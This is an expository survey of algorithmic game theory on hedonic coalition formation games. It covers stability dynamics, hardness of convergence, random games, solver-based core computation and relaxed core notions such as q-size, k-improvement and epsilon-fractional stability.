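The problem is easy when a coalition's members can veto departures, but not when they can only veto arrivals. Suppose an agent joins an existing coalition only if she likes someone in it. Values are symmetric, so that member likes her too and will veto her departure, which means she never moves again. Before joining, she can leave her original coalition to be alone at most once. Each agent therefore makes at most two moves, so 50 agents make at most 100.

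Vetoes on joining help agents reach a stable partition if leaving is also restricted. If everyone starts alone, every coalition that forms consists of agents who do not dislike one another. Nobody can then leave such a coalition under any rule that requires at least one other member to want the departing agent gone, so each agent moves at most once.

Majority votes require a different potential function. It is the number of pairs in the same coalition who like each other minus the number who dislike each other. Suppose an agent can leave a coalition only if more than half of the members with an opinion want her to go, and join one only if more than half want her to come. Every move then raises the difference by at least 1. With 50 agents, the difference lies between −1,225 and 1,225, so there are at most 2,450 moves, however large the values are.

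Requiring consent based on the sum of the members' values does not make the problem easy. In a symmetric game, the members' values for an agent add up to her own utility from being with them. She can therefore leave whenever her present utility is not positive and join any coalition where her utility would not be negative. Gairing and Savani choose the values so that every agent who wants to switch between the two main coalitions has negative utility in her present one and would have positive utility in the other, which means the consent requirement has no effect.

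### Moves that hurt nobody

Under contractual individual stability, an agent may move only if it gains and no other agent loses. Every move therefore raises the sum of utilities, even if values are not symmetric, so the process must end.

Agents may still take a long time to reach a stable partition. When values are not symmetric, an agent may like the members of her coalition while they are indifferent to her, so nothing stops her from leaving for a better coalition. Zech and Bullinger construct additively separable games in which agents who start alone can make exponentially many such moves before the partition is stable.

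The algorithm by Aziz and colleagues, in which each leader forms a new coalition or joins an earlier one, avoids such long sequences of moves. In 2025, however, Bullinger and colleagues found that it can return an unstable partition.

Their example has four agents. Agent 1 values agents 2 and 4 at −1 each. Agent 3 values agent 1 at 3, and agents 2 and 4 at 2 each. Agent 4 values agent 2 at 1, and all other values are 0. Suppose the algorithm considers the agents in numerical order.

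1. Agents 1 and 2 like nobody, so each forms a coalition alone.
2. Agent 3 can get 2 in a new coalition with agent 4, 3 by joining agent 1, or 2 by joining agent 2. She joins agent 1, who then keeps agent 4 out.
3. Agent 4 joins agent 2 and gets 1.

The result is {1, 3}, {2, 4}. But agent 3 would now get 2 + 2 = 4 by moving to {2, 4}, and no one would object because the other three all value her at 0. When agent 3 chose agent 1, the algorithm did not consider that agent 4 could still join agent 2.

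In the corrected algorithm, an agent who joins an earlier coalition can bring along unassigned agents she likes. Agent 3 would get a value of 3 from joining agent 1, and a value of 4 from joining agent 2 and bringing agent 4. She therefore joins agent 2 with agent 4, and the resulting partition, {1}, {2, 3, 4}, is stable.

The general proof distinguishes decision makers, who chose their coalition, from agents whom someone else brought into it. Only decision makers can reject agents who try to join later.

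- An agent whom a decision maker brought along cannot leave, because the decision maker likes her and vetoes the move.
- A decision maker never loses from later arrivals, because nobody she dislikes can join. If another coalition formed after her turn, all its members were still unassigned when she chose, so she could have formed a coalition with all those she likes.
- If the other coalition already existed, she could have joined it and brought along everyone she likes among its later members. The only exception is if one of its decision makers disliked her, and that agent still vetoes her arrival.

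Each agent chooses at most once, from at most n options, so the algorithm runs in polynomial time. A contractually individually stable partition is therefore easy to find in every additively separable game, as Aziz and colleagues had claimed.

### Short routes that are hard to find

The algorithm can leave an agent worse off than if she were alone. If x likes y but y dislikes x, x may bring y into her coalition and then veto y's departure. This cannot happen if everyone starts alone and makes only contractual individual moves. Nobody joins a coalition that gives her negative utility, and later moves by others cannot harm her, so the final partition is individually rational.

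Zech and Bullinger prove that if n agents can reach a partition into k coalitions in this way, they can reach it in at most n − k moves. For 50 agents and ten coalitions, that is at most 40 moves.

The proof shortens an existing sequence of moves. Each final coalition contains exactly one agent who never moved, called its owner. In the new sequence, every other agent moves only once, from being alone to joining the owner of her final coalition. These agents move in the order of their last moves in the original sequence.

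Each of these moves is allowed. When agent a made her last move in the original sequence, the coalition she joined contained everyone who is there in the new sequence, and perhaps others who left later. No member of that coalition objected then, so none objects now. Agent a would have vetoed the departure of anyone she liked, so she gets at least as much without the agents who left as she did with them.

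This construction requires knowing the final partition in advance, and finding that partition may take exponentially many moves. No one knows whether a polynomial-time algorithm can find a partition that is both contractually individually stable and individually rational. It is NP-hard to decide whether contractual individual moves from a given starting partition can lead to an individually rational one.

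The long sequences depend on one-sided relationships, in which one agent likes another who is indifferent to her. If only s agents like someone who is indifferent to them, Zech and Bullinger can limit the process to sˢ + n moves. Their method lets all the other agents move first, and those agents never need to move again. With 50 agents, the limit is 306 moves if s is 4, but more than 10 billion if s is 10.

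### Games where moves may never end

For most other stability notions, agents in a game without symmetric values may keep moving forever. One can then ask, for a given game and starting partition, whether some sequence of moves leads to a stable partition (possible convergence) and whether every sequence of moves ends (necessary convergence).

In some games, agents moving one at a time can reach a Nash stable partition but may also cycle forever. Suppose agent a values b at 1 and c at −2, b values a at −1 and c at 1, and c values b at 1 and a at 0. Everyone starts alone. If c joins b, the partition is stable, because a would get 1 − 2 = −1 by joining them. But if a joins b first, b can leave to be alone, a can join b again, and these two moves can repeat forever.

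In *Reaching Individually Stable Coalition Structures*, Brandt, Bullinger and Wilczynski (2022) study both questions for individual stability. They consider anonymous games, fractional games, games in which agents only approve or disapprove of coalitions, and diversity games, in which agents of two types care about the mix of types in their coalition. Some of their convergence proofs need several potential functions at once, because no single quantity rises with every move. They also find games, some by computer search, in which the agents can never reach a stable partition. Even symmetric fractional games may have no individually stable partition. The potential argument fails for these games because utilities are divided by coalition size, so a newcomer changes how much each existing member contributes to the others' utilities.

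Restricting who can form a coalition can help agents reach a stable partition. *Individually Stable Dynamics in Coalition Formation over Graphs* (2024) examines which communication networks and preferences guarantee that the agents' own moves lead to an individually stable partition. For star-shaped networks, it also gives an upper bound on the number of moves needed.

Agents' values may also change as others move. In *Causes of Stability in Dynamic Coalition Formation* (2022), Boehmer, Bullinger and Kerkmann study resentment, where agents value others less when those others leave their coalition, and appreciation, where agents value others more when they join it. Suppose a values b at 1 and this value drops by 1 whenever b leaves her. After the first departure, a values b at 0 and has no reason to follow, so the pursuit ends. Boehmer et al. prove that resentment guarantees convergence in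 additively separable games if agents only make moves that leave them better off than being alone. Appreciation usually does not guarantee convergence. In their simulations with changing values, Nash dynamics ended quickly.

### One unstable game is enough

Zech and Bullinger prove a general theorem that if a class of games contains even one No-instance for a stability notion, deciding possible convergence is NP-hard for that class and deciding necessary convergence is coNP-hard. The theorem covers additively separable, fractional, and modified fractional games, the last of which divide an agent's total value by the number of other members of its coalition. Proofs that stability is hard to decide usually need a new construction built around a particular No-instance.

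The stability notion must allow only moves that benefit the mover and must allow every move that nobody objects to. Whether it allows a move may depend only on how the utilities of the agents involved change, and larger gains must never make an allowed move forbidden. All voting rules with quotas meet these conditions. Zech and Bullinger show that both convergence questions are hard for every pair of quotas unless both quotas are 1. That case is contractual individual stability, where the moves always end.

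The proof turns an exact cover into a sequence of moves. The permitted triples are again {a, b, c}, {b, c, d} and {d, e, f}. Each element and each triple has an agent. The three agents for the triples start in a coalition with an agent α. There are also two "grouping" agents, because an exact cover here uses two triples.

Element agents can join either grouping agent. A triple agent can leave α only for a coalition that consists of a grouping agent and the three elements in her triple, and nobody leaves or joins that coalition afterwards. Two triple agents can therefore leave only if their triples share no element and so form an exact cover. Another agent, β, likes α but dislikes the triple agents, and she joins α only after two of them have left. Her move frees her former partner, γ.

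What γ does next depends on the question.

- For possible convergence, the game also contains agents who would otherwise keep moving forever. Each coalition in which they start has its own copy of the construction, and the γ agents can join these coalitions and end the movement. A stable partition is then reachable exactly when there is an exact cover.
- For necessary convergence, γ is one of the agents in a game where endless movement is possible only if she takes part. The agents can then keep moving forever exactly when there is an exact cover.

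We can get the second kind of game from any No-instance. We start with everyone alone and remove agents one by one until every sequence of moves must end. The last agent we removed takes the role of γ.

Unlike Peters and Elkind's theorem, this result is about which partitions agents can reach from a given start, and a stable partition may exist that they cannot reach. The result shows only that the problems are hard, not that possible convergence is in NP. A sequence of moves to a stable partition may be exponentially long, so it is not always a short proof that convergence is possible.

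### What happens in random games

Hardness proofs use carefully designed games, so we cannot infer from them whether stable partitions are rare. In *Stability in Random Hedonic Games*, Bullinger and Kraiczy (2024) study how likely a stable partition is to exist as the number of agents grows. They consider additively separable games in which every agent's value for every other agent is drawn independently from the same distribution.

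The grand coalition is usually contractually Nash stable, because an agent can leave it only if no other agent values her positively. If each value is independently positive with probability ½, the chance that at least one of 20 agents is free to leave is about 1 in 26,000. If no value can be positive, the partition in which every agent is alone is stable.

If values are uniformly distributed over an interval with a positive average, the grand coalition is very likely to be Nash stable in a large game, because each agent's total value for it grows in proportion to the number of agents, while random fluctuations grow only with the square root of that number. If values are uniform between −1 and 1, the average is 0, and about half the agents would rather be alone than in the grand coalition. Bullinger and Kraiczy design a three-stage algorithm for this case.

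1. It divides the agents into 20 equal groups. Within each group, it forms small cliques whose members all value one another at ½ or more. Two agents do so with probability 1/16.
2. It merges one clique from each group into a larger coalition, as long as the merger costs nobody too much. Members of a clique get so much from one another that their total utility stays positive.
3. It adds each remaining agent to a different coalition in which her utility is positive.

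With 65,536 agents, the cliques are pairs and the merged coalitions have 40 members. In general, coalition size grows with the logarithm of the number of agents.

The mergers are needed because small cliques cannot keep everyone else out. An outsider is acceptable to all s members of a coalition with probability about 2⁻ˢ. For n agents, a clique has about (log₂ n)/8 members, so this probability is about n^(−1/8), which is far too high with so many outsiders. A merged coalition is 20 times as large, which lowers the probability to about n^(−2.5). There are at most n² outsider-coalition pairs, so very likely no outsider is acceptable to all members of a merged coalition.

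For the same reason, almost certainly every agent has someone in her coalition who likes her and would veto her departure. As n grows, the probability that the partition is both individually stable and contractually Nash stable approaches 1, while the probability that the game has any Nash stable partition approaches 0. In large games of this kind, a veto on either joining or leaving is therefore enough to make it very likely that a stable partition exists.

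These results describe very large games. The proof's upper bound on the probability that a merger fails drops below 1 only when n has hundreds of thousands of digits, although the algorithm may well succeed for much smaller n. The model also assumes that values are independent, but real people often like those who like them, and some people are popular with almost everyone.

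## How do researchers work with the core when it cannot be checked efficiently?

Some researchers compute the core anyway, which works for small games. Others weaken the requirement so that fewer groups count as blocking, then ask whether a stable partition always exists and how much the ignored groups could gain.

### Two solvers in a loop

General-purpose solvers can often solve large instances of many NP-complete problems quickly, although they can also take exponential time. A SAT solver looks for a way to make a logical formula true, and an integer-programming solver looks for whole numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities.

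An integer-programming solver can look for a Nash stable partition of an additively separable game in a single run. For every pair of agents i and j, let xᵢⱼ be 1 if they are together and 0 otherwise. Inequalities of the form xᵢⱼ + xⱼₖ − xᵢₖ ≤ 1 ensure that i is with k whenever both are with j. Stability then requires, for every two agents i and k,

Σ vᵢ(j) · xᵢⱼ ≥ vᵢ(k) + Σ vᵢ(j) · xₖⱼ,

where the first sum covers all j other than i, and the second all j other than i and k. The left side is i's present utility, and the right side is what she would get by joining k. If she is already with k, the two sides are equal and the inequality has no effect. Another inequality for each agent requires that she would not rather be alone. With 50 agents, this makes 1,225 variables and 61,300 inequalities.

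A partition is in the core if every coalition S has at least one member who already gets as much as she would in S. With fifty agents, that makes about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ conditions, one for each coalition. Instead of listing them all, we can alternate between two solvers and add conditions only when they are needed.

1. The first solver looks for a partition that satisfies all conditions so far. If there is none, the core is empty.
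2. The second solver looks for a coalition that blocks this partition. If there is none, the partition is core stable.
3. Otherwise, we add the condition for that coalition and return to step 1.

In the earlier three-agent game, only pairs are acceptable, and a likes b best, b likes c best and c likes a best. The first solver might start with everyone alone, which {a, b} blocks. To prevent this, a partition must contain {a, b} or {b, c}. The solver then tries {a, b}, {c}, which {b, c} blocks, so the partition must also contain {b, c} or {a, c}. Only {b, c}, {a} meets both conditions, but {a, c} blocks it, which adds a third condition that the partition contain {a, c} or {a, b}. No partition meets all three conditions, so the core is empty.

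Every round rules out at least one partition, so the loop always ends, but it may take exponentially many rounds. Peters expects solvers to handle Nash stability in many practical cases, but thinks finding a core stable partition will probably require exponentially many calls to them. If polynomially many calls were always enough, deciding core existence would be in Pᴺᴾ. Since this problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, Pᴺᴾ would then equal Σ₂ᵖ, which most complexity theorists consider very unlikely. Bullinger and Gilboa make a similar point about popular partitions. The argument concerns the worst case, and in some games a few coalitions may rule out every partition, as they do here.

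Checking a given partition takes only one call to the second solver. For an additively separable game with 50 agents, this solver needs just 50 yes/no variables, one for whether each agent is in the blocking coalition.

### Exhaustive search and heuristics

Collins, Etemadidavan and Khallouli (2020), in *Generating Empirical Core Size Distributions of Hedonic Games*, computed the core by comparing every partition with every coalition. They generated a million games for each number of agents from 2 to 13, with each agent ranking all the coalitions she could belong to in a random order without ties. A single game with 15 agents would need about 45 trillion comparisons. Vernon-Bido and Collins (2021), in *Finding Core Members of Cooperative Games Using Agent-Based Modeling*, estimate that these comparisons would take 3.5 hours on one processor core, and that a game with 20 agents would take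 500 years.

*ε-fractional Core Stability in Hedonic Games* (Fioravanti, Flammini and colleagues, 2023) cites the experiment as evidence that few random games have an empty core and that the share falls as the number of agents grows, but Collins and colleagues themselves call the chance of an empty core significant. For three agents, we can count by hand that exactly 100 of the 13,824 possible games (about 0.7%) have an empty core, and all 100 contain a cycle like the one above. However, random rankings are unlike additively separable preferences, because an agent may love a coalition and hate the same coalition with one more member.

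Vernon-Bido and Collins tested a heuristic, a method that often finds a solution but does not guarantee one. It repeatedly picks agents or coalitions at random and tries a change, such as forming a pair, merging two coalitions or splitting one. They tested it on glove games with three to nine agents. In these games, each agent owns some left and right gloves, and each member of a coalition receives an equal share of the value of the complete pairs the coalition can make.

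The heuristic reached a core stable partition in 3,363 of 3,500 runs (96.1%). Of the 137 failures, 122 were in games with eight agents. In one such game, every core stable partition contains the same coalition of three agents. Those agents were in three different coalitions when the process got stuck, and the heuristic considers at most two agents or coalitions at a time.

Glove games are an easy test for the heuristic because all members of a coalition get the same payoff, so the games have a common ranking and a core stable partition always exists. The heuristic's performance in other games is still unknown.

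Even if a heuristic finds a core stable partition, someone still has to verify it. Checking every coalition is much easier than searching all partitions. At a million tests per second, a computer can do it in about a second for 20 agents and in 18 minutes for 30.

### Only small groups may block

*Relaxed Core Stability in Fractional Hedonic Games* (Fanelli, Monaco and Moscardelli, 2021) calls a partition q-size core stable if no coalition of at most q agents blocks it. With 50 agents and q = 3, there are only 20,875 coalitions to check. For any fixed q, the check takes polynomial time, so deciding whether such a partition exists is in NP.

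Fanelli and colleagues prove that fractional games with symmetric, non-negative values always have a 2-size core stable partition, and that they also have a 3-size core stable partition if all values are 0 or 1. The guarantee fails at size 11, because in the 40-agent game with an empty core, every partition has a blocking coalition of at most 11 agents. For games with values 0 and 1, sizes 4 to 10 remain open.

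In additively separable games, the guarantee fails earlier, since even a 2-size core stable partition may not exist. At the round table of five, every partition has a blocking coalition of one or two agents. With symmetric values, a 2-size core stable partition always exists, as Demeulemeester and Peters (2024) show in *Quantifying Core Stability Relaxations in Hedonic Games*. (This is Jannik Peters, while the earlier results on the core are by Dominik Peters.) We can construct one by repeatedly pairing the two free agents who value each other most, as long as that value is not negative. Any other pair then has a member who already has a partner she values at least as much. A 3-size core stable partition may not exist even with symmetric values, because in the six-agent game with an empty core, every partition has a blocking coalition of at most three agents.

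We can also restrict which groups may block without limiting their size. In *Local Core Stability in Simple Symmetric Fractional Hedonic Games*, Carosi, Monaco and Moscardelli (2019) allow only cliques to deviate. A stable partition then always exists, but checking whether a given partition is stable is still hard. Every blocking coalition in the reduction from Clique is a clique, so the reduction also proves hardness for this weaker form of stability.

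### Every member must gain enough

In the second relaxation by Fanelli and colleagues, a partition is k-improvement core stable if no coalition would raise every member's utility by more than a factor of k. Setting k = 1 gives the ordinary core. A higher k can make a stable partition easy to construct, though it doesn't reduce the number of coalitions to check.

In symmetric fractional games without negative values, we can again pair the agents who value each other most. Suppose there are 50 agents and the first two value each other at v, the highest value in the game. Each gets v/2. In any coalition of s agents, nobody gets more than v(s − 1)/s, which is at most 0.98v. So neither can raise her utility by more than a factor of 1.96, and both stay out of any coalition that blocks at that factor. The same argument applies to each later pair, because they have the highest value among the agents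 who remain. For n agents, the factor is 2(1 − 1/n).

If all values are 0 or 1, a partition for k = 3/2 always exists, and a computer can find one in polynomial time. A partition does not always exist for k = 100/99, where members of a blocking coalition must gain more than about 1%. The smallest k that always works is unknown.

Any k-improvement core stable partition also has at least 1/(2k) of the best possible total utility, as Fanelli and colleagues prove. To see why, take any coalition from the best partition. It does not block the stable partition, so at least one member's utility in the coalition is at most k times her utility in the stable partition. We remove her and repeat the argument with the remaining members. Each pair's value is counted once, when the first of the two is removed, so the counted values add up to at least half of the coalition's total utility. That total is therefore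 at most 2k times what its members get in the stable partition.

A factor makes sense only if utilities are numbers. For matching problems with rankings, *Approximately Stable Matching* (Moscardelli, 2025) instead lets a pair block only if both agents move up at least k places in their rankings.

### From small groups to large ones

If no small group blocks a partition, large groups can also gain only a limited amount by deviating. Demeulemeester and Peters proved Fanelli and colleagues' conjecture that in symmetric fractional games, every q-size core stable partition is also q/(q − 1)-improvement core stable. For example, with q = 3, if none of the 20,875 groups of up to three agents blocks a partition of 50 agents in such a game, no group of any size can raise every member's utility by more than 50%.

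Suppose q = 3, so no triple can block, and a group of five wants to deviate. The proof divides the group into two pairs and one remaining agent. If she joined either pair, at least one of the three would not gain. The pairs are chosen so that this is always the remaining agent, because if it were someone else, swapping the two would give a better choice of pairs. Since she gains in neither triple, her values for the two agents in each pair add up to at most 3u, where u is her current utility. Her utility in the group of five is therefore at most (3u + 3u)/5 = 1.2u.

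In additively separable games with symmetric values, the same method gives a much weaker bound. A group of m agents can improve by a factor of up to 1 + ⌊(m − 2)/(q − 1)⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. The table shows both bounds for 50 agents.

| Largest group checked | Number of groups | Maximum factor, fractional | Maximum factor, additively separable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,275 | 2 | 49 |
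| 3 | 20,875 | 1.5 | 25 |
| 4 | 251,175 | 1.33 | 17 |
| 5 | 2,369,935 | 1.25 | 13 |
| 10 | about 13.4 billion | 1.11 | 6 |

The factor of 25 can occur. Suppose 50 agents are split into two sets of 25, and agents value each other at 1 if they are in different sets and at 0 otherwise. In a partition into 25 mixed pairs, everyone gets 1. In any group of three, someone gets at most 1, so no such group blocks. In the grand coalition, everyone would get 25.

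For fractional games, the exact bound depends on the size of the group, and a larger group may gain less. Suppose everyone currently has utility 1, no group of up to three blocks, and all values are 1 or 2. Three agents cannot all value one another at 2, because each would get 4/3 and the three would block. In a group of four, every agent can have two partners worth 2 and one worth 1, which gives each agent 5/4. In a group of five, at least one agent has no more than two partners worth 2 and gets at most 6/5.

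Demeulemeester and Peters found this pattern by using an integer-programming solver to search for values that let a large group gain as much as possible while no small group can block. They also used the solver to confirm that their bound is exact in many cases with groups of up to 13. But for q = 5 and a group of ten in a fractional game, the proof gives a factor of 1.2, while the best example reaches only 1.156.

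All these bounds require symmetric values. Suppose a values b at 1,000, b values c at 1,000, c values a at 1,000, and all other values among the three are 0. Each currently gets 1 from an agent outside this group. In any pair, one of the two would get 0, so no pair blocks, but all three would gain a lot by leaving together. Replacing 1,000 with a larger number increases the factor by which they gain, without limit.

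### A small share of coalitions may block

Fioravanti and colleagues call a partition ε-fractional core stable if fewer than a fraction ε of all coalitions block it. We can test this by sampling coalitions. For each draw, we toss a coin for every agent to decide whether she is in the coalition, then check whether it blocks the partition. If at least 1% of coalitions blocked the partition, the chance of finding none in 300 independent draws would be at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So if we find no blocking coalition in 300 draws, we can conclude at the 95% confidence level that fewer than 1% of coalitions block the partition, however many agents there are.

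For fractional games in which all values are 0 or 1, a polynomial-time algorithm always finds a partition where only a very small share ε of coalitions are blocking. The bound on ε shrinks exponentially in the cube root of the number of agents. The algorithm ensures that many agents are very unlikely to gain from a random coalition. A random coalition leaves out all g of these agents with probability 2⁻ᵍ.

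Random coalitions usually contain about half of all agents, and the algorithm uses this in two ways.

- If enough agents have a substantial number of non-friends, it places some of them in small groups with friends. An agent who likes half of the others gets about ½ in a random coalition, but ⅔ in a group with two friends.
- If almost everyone likes nearly everyone else, it forms a coalition of at least three quarters of the agents, in which some agents like every other member. They could gain only in an even larger coalition, which a random draw rarely produces.

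The guarantee is mainly theoretical. With the constants in the proof, ε falls below 1% only when there are hundreds of millions of agents, although the algorithm may do better in practice.

Anonymous games have similar guarantees. The bound is strongest if all agents' preferences are single-peaked, meaning that coalition sizes can be ordered so that every agent likes a size less the further it is from her favourite. Then ε can be as low as 4/2^(n/4), or about 0.07% for 50 agents. The algorithms do not need all preferences in advance. For a fractional game with 50 agents and values 0 and 1, a few hundred random coalitions and their members' utilities are very likely to be enough to determine every value.

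### Are these the groups that matter?

A relaxed notion is only useful if the groups it ignores are unlikely to deviate. This condition is a serious problem for ε-fractional stability, because small groups make up a tiny share of all coalitions. With 50 agents, only one coalition in 54 billion has three or fewer members, and one in 84,000 has ten or fewer. Every group of up to ten agents could block a partition, and the partition would still almost certainly pass the test with 300 draws.

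A partition can satisfy this notion even if every agent would rather be alone. Suppose 50 agents have the same preferences over coalition size, with size 1 first and size 25 second. The algorithm for anonymous games concentrates on sizes near 25, so it can form two groups of 25. Only the 50 single-agent coalitions block this partition, out of about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ possible coalitions. Fioravanti and colleagues acknowledge that their notion does not guarantee individual rationality. They think they could change the algorithm to ensure it, possibly with a larger ε.

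Sampling small groups more often would address the problem but weaken the guarantee. An unrestricted distribution could draw only coalitions of agents from a small game with an empty core. One such anonymous game has seven agents, who form fewer than 2⁷ = 128 coalitions. At least one of these blocks any given partition, so if all are equally likely to be drawn, ε cannot fall below about 1/128, however many other agents there are. For anonymous games, Fioravanti and colleagues therefore allow only distributions in which no coalition is more than a fixed number of times as likely as another. Small groups are still rarely drawn under this limit.

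Fanelli and colleagues defend the other two relaxations on practical grounds. The members of a large group must find one another and coordinate, and a tiny gain may not justify moving, so such deviations may never happen in large, decentralised systems. This argument supports ignoring large groups or small gains, but it counts against uniform sampling, which mostly tests large groups, of about half the agents.

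The argument is also more convincing for some games than for others. In symmetric fractional games, the groups we ignore can gain only a limited factor. In the game with two sets of 25, by contrast, checking groups of three misses a possible 25-fold gain. Two agents from each set could double their utility by leaving together, and four agents are few enough to coordinate.

A factor is also a crude way to represent the utility an agent loses by moving. With k = 3/2, an agent with utility 100 must get more than 150 to count as willing to move, while for an agent with utility 0 any gain is enough. If every agent loses the same amount by moving, a minimum absolute gain would make more sense. Fanelli and colleagues suggest combining a size limit with a factor, which would at least rule out deviations that are both small and barely profitable.

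### When groups keep deviating

Agents can also look for a stable partition by letting one blocking coalition after another form, but this process may never end. In Woeginger's three-agent game, the pairs replace one another in an endless cycle. Such cycles can occur even when the core is nonempty. If all three agents liked the grand coalition best, it would be core stable, but the pairs could still replace one another forever as long as the three never formed it.

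Even a single step can be difficult, since finding a blocking coalition is often NP-hard. Limiting group size makes each step easy, and Fanelli and colleagues show that the process is guaranteed to end in some cases.

In symmetric fractional games without negative values, the sequence of deviations always ends if only single agents and pairs may deviate. Both members of a pair get the same utility, half of their mutual value. Suppose a and b value each other at 4, b and c at 6, and c and d at 8, and all other values are 0. The table lists the utilities of everyone who has moved or lost a partner so far, from highest to lowest.

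| New pair | Utilities |
|---|---|
| {a, b} | 2, 2 |
| {b, c} | 3, 3, 0 |
| {c, d} | 4, 4, 0, 0 |
| {a, b} | 4, 4, 2, 2 |

Each list is higher than the one before at the first place where they differ. An agent who leaves a partner had the same utility as that partner and now has more, so the members of the new pair get more utility than those of any pair it breaks up. The lists therefore never repeat, and the process ends. The same reasoning works when only cliques may deviate and values are 0 or 1, because all members of a clique get the same utility.

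If groups of three may deviate too and all values are 0 or 1, members of the same group can have different utilities. The proof instead counts three kinds of coalitions: triangles of mutual friends, pairs of friends, and "paths", in which one agent is friends with two others who are not friends with each other. After each deviation, one of the following happens.

1. The number of triangles rises.
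2. It stays the same, and the number of pairs and paths together rises.
3. Both stay the same, and the number of paths rises.

With 50 agents, there are at most 16 triangles, 25 pairs and paths combined, and 16 paths, so the process ends after fewer than 17 · 26 · 17 = 7,514 deviations.

The process also ends in symmetric fractional games without negative values if groups of any size may deviate but every member must more than double her utility. If the members of such a group have a total utility of U before deviating, they gain more than U. The agents they leave behind lose at most the utility they received from the deviators. Since values are symmetric, the deviators received the same amount from them, so this loss is at most U. The total utility of all agents therefore rises with every deviation.

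Fanelli and colleagues do not give a polynomial bound on the number of deviations for pairs with arbitrary values or for groups that must double their utility. They also leave open the largest group size and the smallest factor for which the process always ends.
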